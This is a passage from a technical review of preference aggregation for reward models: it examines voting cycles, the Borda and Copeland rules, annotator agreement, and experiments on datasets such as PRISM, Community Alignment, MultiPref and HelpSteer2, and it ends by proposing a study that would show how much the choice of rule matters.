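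The survey gives stronger evidence about what ordinary datasets miss. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers were secular rather than traditional and favoured self-expression over security. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. Annotators can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer they never see, so low disagreement may only mean that the responses were alike.

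The problem affects even PRISM, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues call the most diverse open preference dataset before theirs. Its annotators are demographically balanced and its responses come from 21 models, but four common methods of adapting a model did poorly at learning preferences on either scale from those responses. Asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values worked much better, and raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60 per cent.

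The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. It includes 2,582 sets of responses that were each judged by at least ten people, and annotators gave a written reason for 44 per cent of the judgments. Those reasons should be better evidence of why people disagree than a researcher's reading of the texts.

### How close a vote has to be

With three responses, Borda can overrule a majority only if that majority is smaller than two thirds. This is because an annotator who prefers B to C gives B at least one more Borda point than C, and an annotator who prefers C gives C at most two more than B.

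If every annotator's ranking is consistent, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only when at least one of those majorities is two thirds or less. Each annotator can hold at most two of the three preferences, so the three majority shares add up to at most 2.

With more responses, Borda can overrule larger majorities, up to eight ninths when there are nine responses. The average majority in HelpSteer2 was 74 per cent, but majorities look larger in small groups of annotators. When three people choose between two responses, the majority is always at least 67 per cent, even if the wider population is evenly divided.

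Random rankings provide a baseline. Suppose annotators rank three responses at random, with every ranking equally likely:

| Number of annotators | Majorities form a cycle | Borda ranks another response above the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | never |
| 5 | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 9.0% |

Even people with no shared opinions therefore produce a cycle among three responses less than a tenth of the time. Real annotators agree more, which probably makes both events rarer, but a population could be divided in a way that makes cycles common.

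### Why cycles become likely with many responses

The claim that cycles are almost certain comes from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025). It proves that with n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − e^(−poly(n)), where poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. The theorem concerns a growing number of responses, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes it as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

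The theorem assumes that each annotator draws a strict ranking at random from what Liu and colleagues call a Luce model, which uses positive weights to make some outcomes more likely than others. Equal weights make all rankings equally likely. The weights need some limits, because extreme ones would make everyone give the same ranking, leaving no cycle. Liu and colleagues keep the weights within fixed limits in a related theorem, which shows that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as responses are added.

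Ranking more responses makes cycles more likely because there are more groups of three that can form one. If three annotators rank at random, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Nine responses contain 84 groups, so they produce between four and five cycles on average. Four responses contain only four groups, and a Condorcet winner exists eight times out of nine.

If annotators all make independent errors about one true ranking, as in Mallows' model, adding more of them makes majority cycles among a fixed set of responses disappear. But if the population's own majorities form a cycle, adding annotators only makes that cycle easier to detect.

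A language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses, so some cycles probably exist for most prompts. But many of these cycles may involve responses of nearly equal quality, such as paraphrases, where it hardly matters which one the model gives. The theorem doesn't show how often cycles occur among the four to nine responses that annotators typically rank, or how often they involve differences that people care about.

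### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* tests its theory on three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot conversations. The experiments reduced each dataset to the share of people who preferred one item to the other in each pair. A pretrained language model converted the text of each item into features, and items with the same features had to get the same score.

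With more features, treating different items alike lost less information, but the scores fitted the remaining preferences less well. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

The second kind of loss doesn't measure how often cycles occur, and the experiments don't report cycle rates. The nineteen annotators' majorities form no cycle, yet the best Bradley-Terry scores still miss every vote count by 0.84 of an annotator. The rise in total loss probably means that fitting stopped too early, because extra features don't raise the lowest achievable loss and the scores were fitted and evaluated on the same data. The experiments used only the Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show what another rule would have chosen.

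### A majority-based reward on deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a linear reward to the same rankings, the Bradley-Terry loss and their linear program for enforcing majority preferences. The rankings came from Google DeepMind's Machine Deliberation dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. The table gives the share of preferences that each fitted reward reversed.

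| Questions | Features | All preferences: linear program | All preferences: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous preferences: linear program | Unanimous preferences: Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 25 | 28.0% | 31.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% |

The first row shows the paper's main result, a drop from 17.51 to 1.39 per cent. Nasipuri and colleagues call this a 16.12 per cent reduction in their introduction, but it is a reduction of 16.12 percentage points. They report no test on new questions, and 768 weights can usually reproduce any set of rankings on 256 questions with four statements each. Since 256 questions is just over half of the sample, the near-perfect fit may partly reflect the number of weights. With fewer features, the advantage shrinks to between 2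 and 9 percentage points.

With 150 to 500 features, the Bradley-Terry reward reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the linear program did. This is probably because the Bradley-Terry loss counts votes, so a 5 to 0 preference matters more than a 3 to 2 one, while the linear program treats them alike. Counting all reversals equally therefore favours the linear program.

The reversal rates also imply that about a quarter of the preferences in the data were unanimous and that at least one person dissented on most pairs. Five people ranking at random would all agree on a given pair only one time in sixteen, so these groups were unanimous about four times as often as chance would produce.

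The Bradley-Terry fit may also have been poor because the optimiser stopped after at most 100 steps and every weight had to lie between −1 and 1. Neither limit is standard in training a large reward model.

### Training on all labels or on the majority's choice

Zhang, Wang and colleagues come closer to ordinary practice. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Bradley-Terry loss, once on every annotator's label and once on only the majority's choice. If every annotator compared every pair among three or more responses, and each response's score could be set freely, the first method would give the Borda order and the second the Copeland order.

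On 500 held-out MultiPref pairs, the model trained on majority labels agreed with annotators 66.3 per cent of the time and the one trained on all labels 64.8 per cent. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3 and 67.8 per cent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The choice of labels had a clearer effect on how far apart the models scored the two responses. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave that choice a 79 per cent chance of being preferred, against 67 per cent for the other model. These correspond to reward gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7, a difference that later training can magnify. Both models also scored the responses nearly as far apart on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

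This experiment can't show how often Borda and Copeland pick different winners, because each prompt has only two responses, and both rules then pick the one that most annotators prefer. Any difference between the trained models has to come from how they generalise across prompts and from the size of their scores.

### Why single labels cannot show which rule matters

Most comparisons in datasets like OpenAI's for InstructGPT have only one label. A label ranking B above C is expected if everyone prefers B, but it is also quite likely if 51 per cent do. The dataset would look the same in both cases, even though Borda and Copeland might agree in the first and disagree in the second.

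A second label on each comparison helps less than one might expect. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first response. Two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time, which is consistent with two very different situations:

- People split 84 to 16 on every comparison. With three responses, no cycle is then possible and Borda cannot overrule any majority.
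- People split evenly on 54 per cent of comparisons and agree completely on the rest. On more than half of the comparisons there is then no majority to follow.

Developers could distinguish these situations by collecting more labels per comparison, but reliably telling a 55 per cent majority from an even split takes about 400 annotators per pair. Ten annotators, the minimum for the shared prompts in Community Alignment, are enough to identify lopsided votes but not close ones.

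In the five-country survey, about 5,000 people saw each prompt, but they chose only their favourite response. First choices are enough to find the plurality winner, but not the Borda, Copeland or Kemeny winner, however many people are surveyed.

A study of how much the rule matters would therefore need a large group of people to rank the same three or more responses to each of many prompts. The responses should differ in ways people care about. Researchers could then count how often the rules pick different winners, and ask some people to rank the same responses again later to see how much of the disagreement is error. To limit the cost, they could concentrate on prompts likely to be contested. Reward models that predict a spread of scores can help a little in finding these. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, the best such model for HelpSteer2 identified the contested one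 about 65 per cent of the time.

The next step would be to train a reward model under each rule on the same rankings, use each reward model to train a language model, and show the language models' answers to people who hadn't taken part. The language models need testing because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model with good properties need not produce a language model that has them. The study could also check a classic criticism of Borda they mention, that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

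People should judge these answers, because language-model judges tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner on 74 per cent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73 per cent of agreed ones. The study would also have to report more than the majority-vote winner, since that measure would favour rules that follow majorities. Average ratings and the ratings of the least satisfied group could rank the same models differently.
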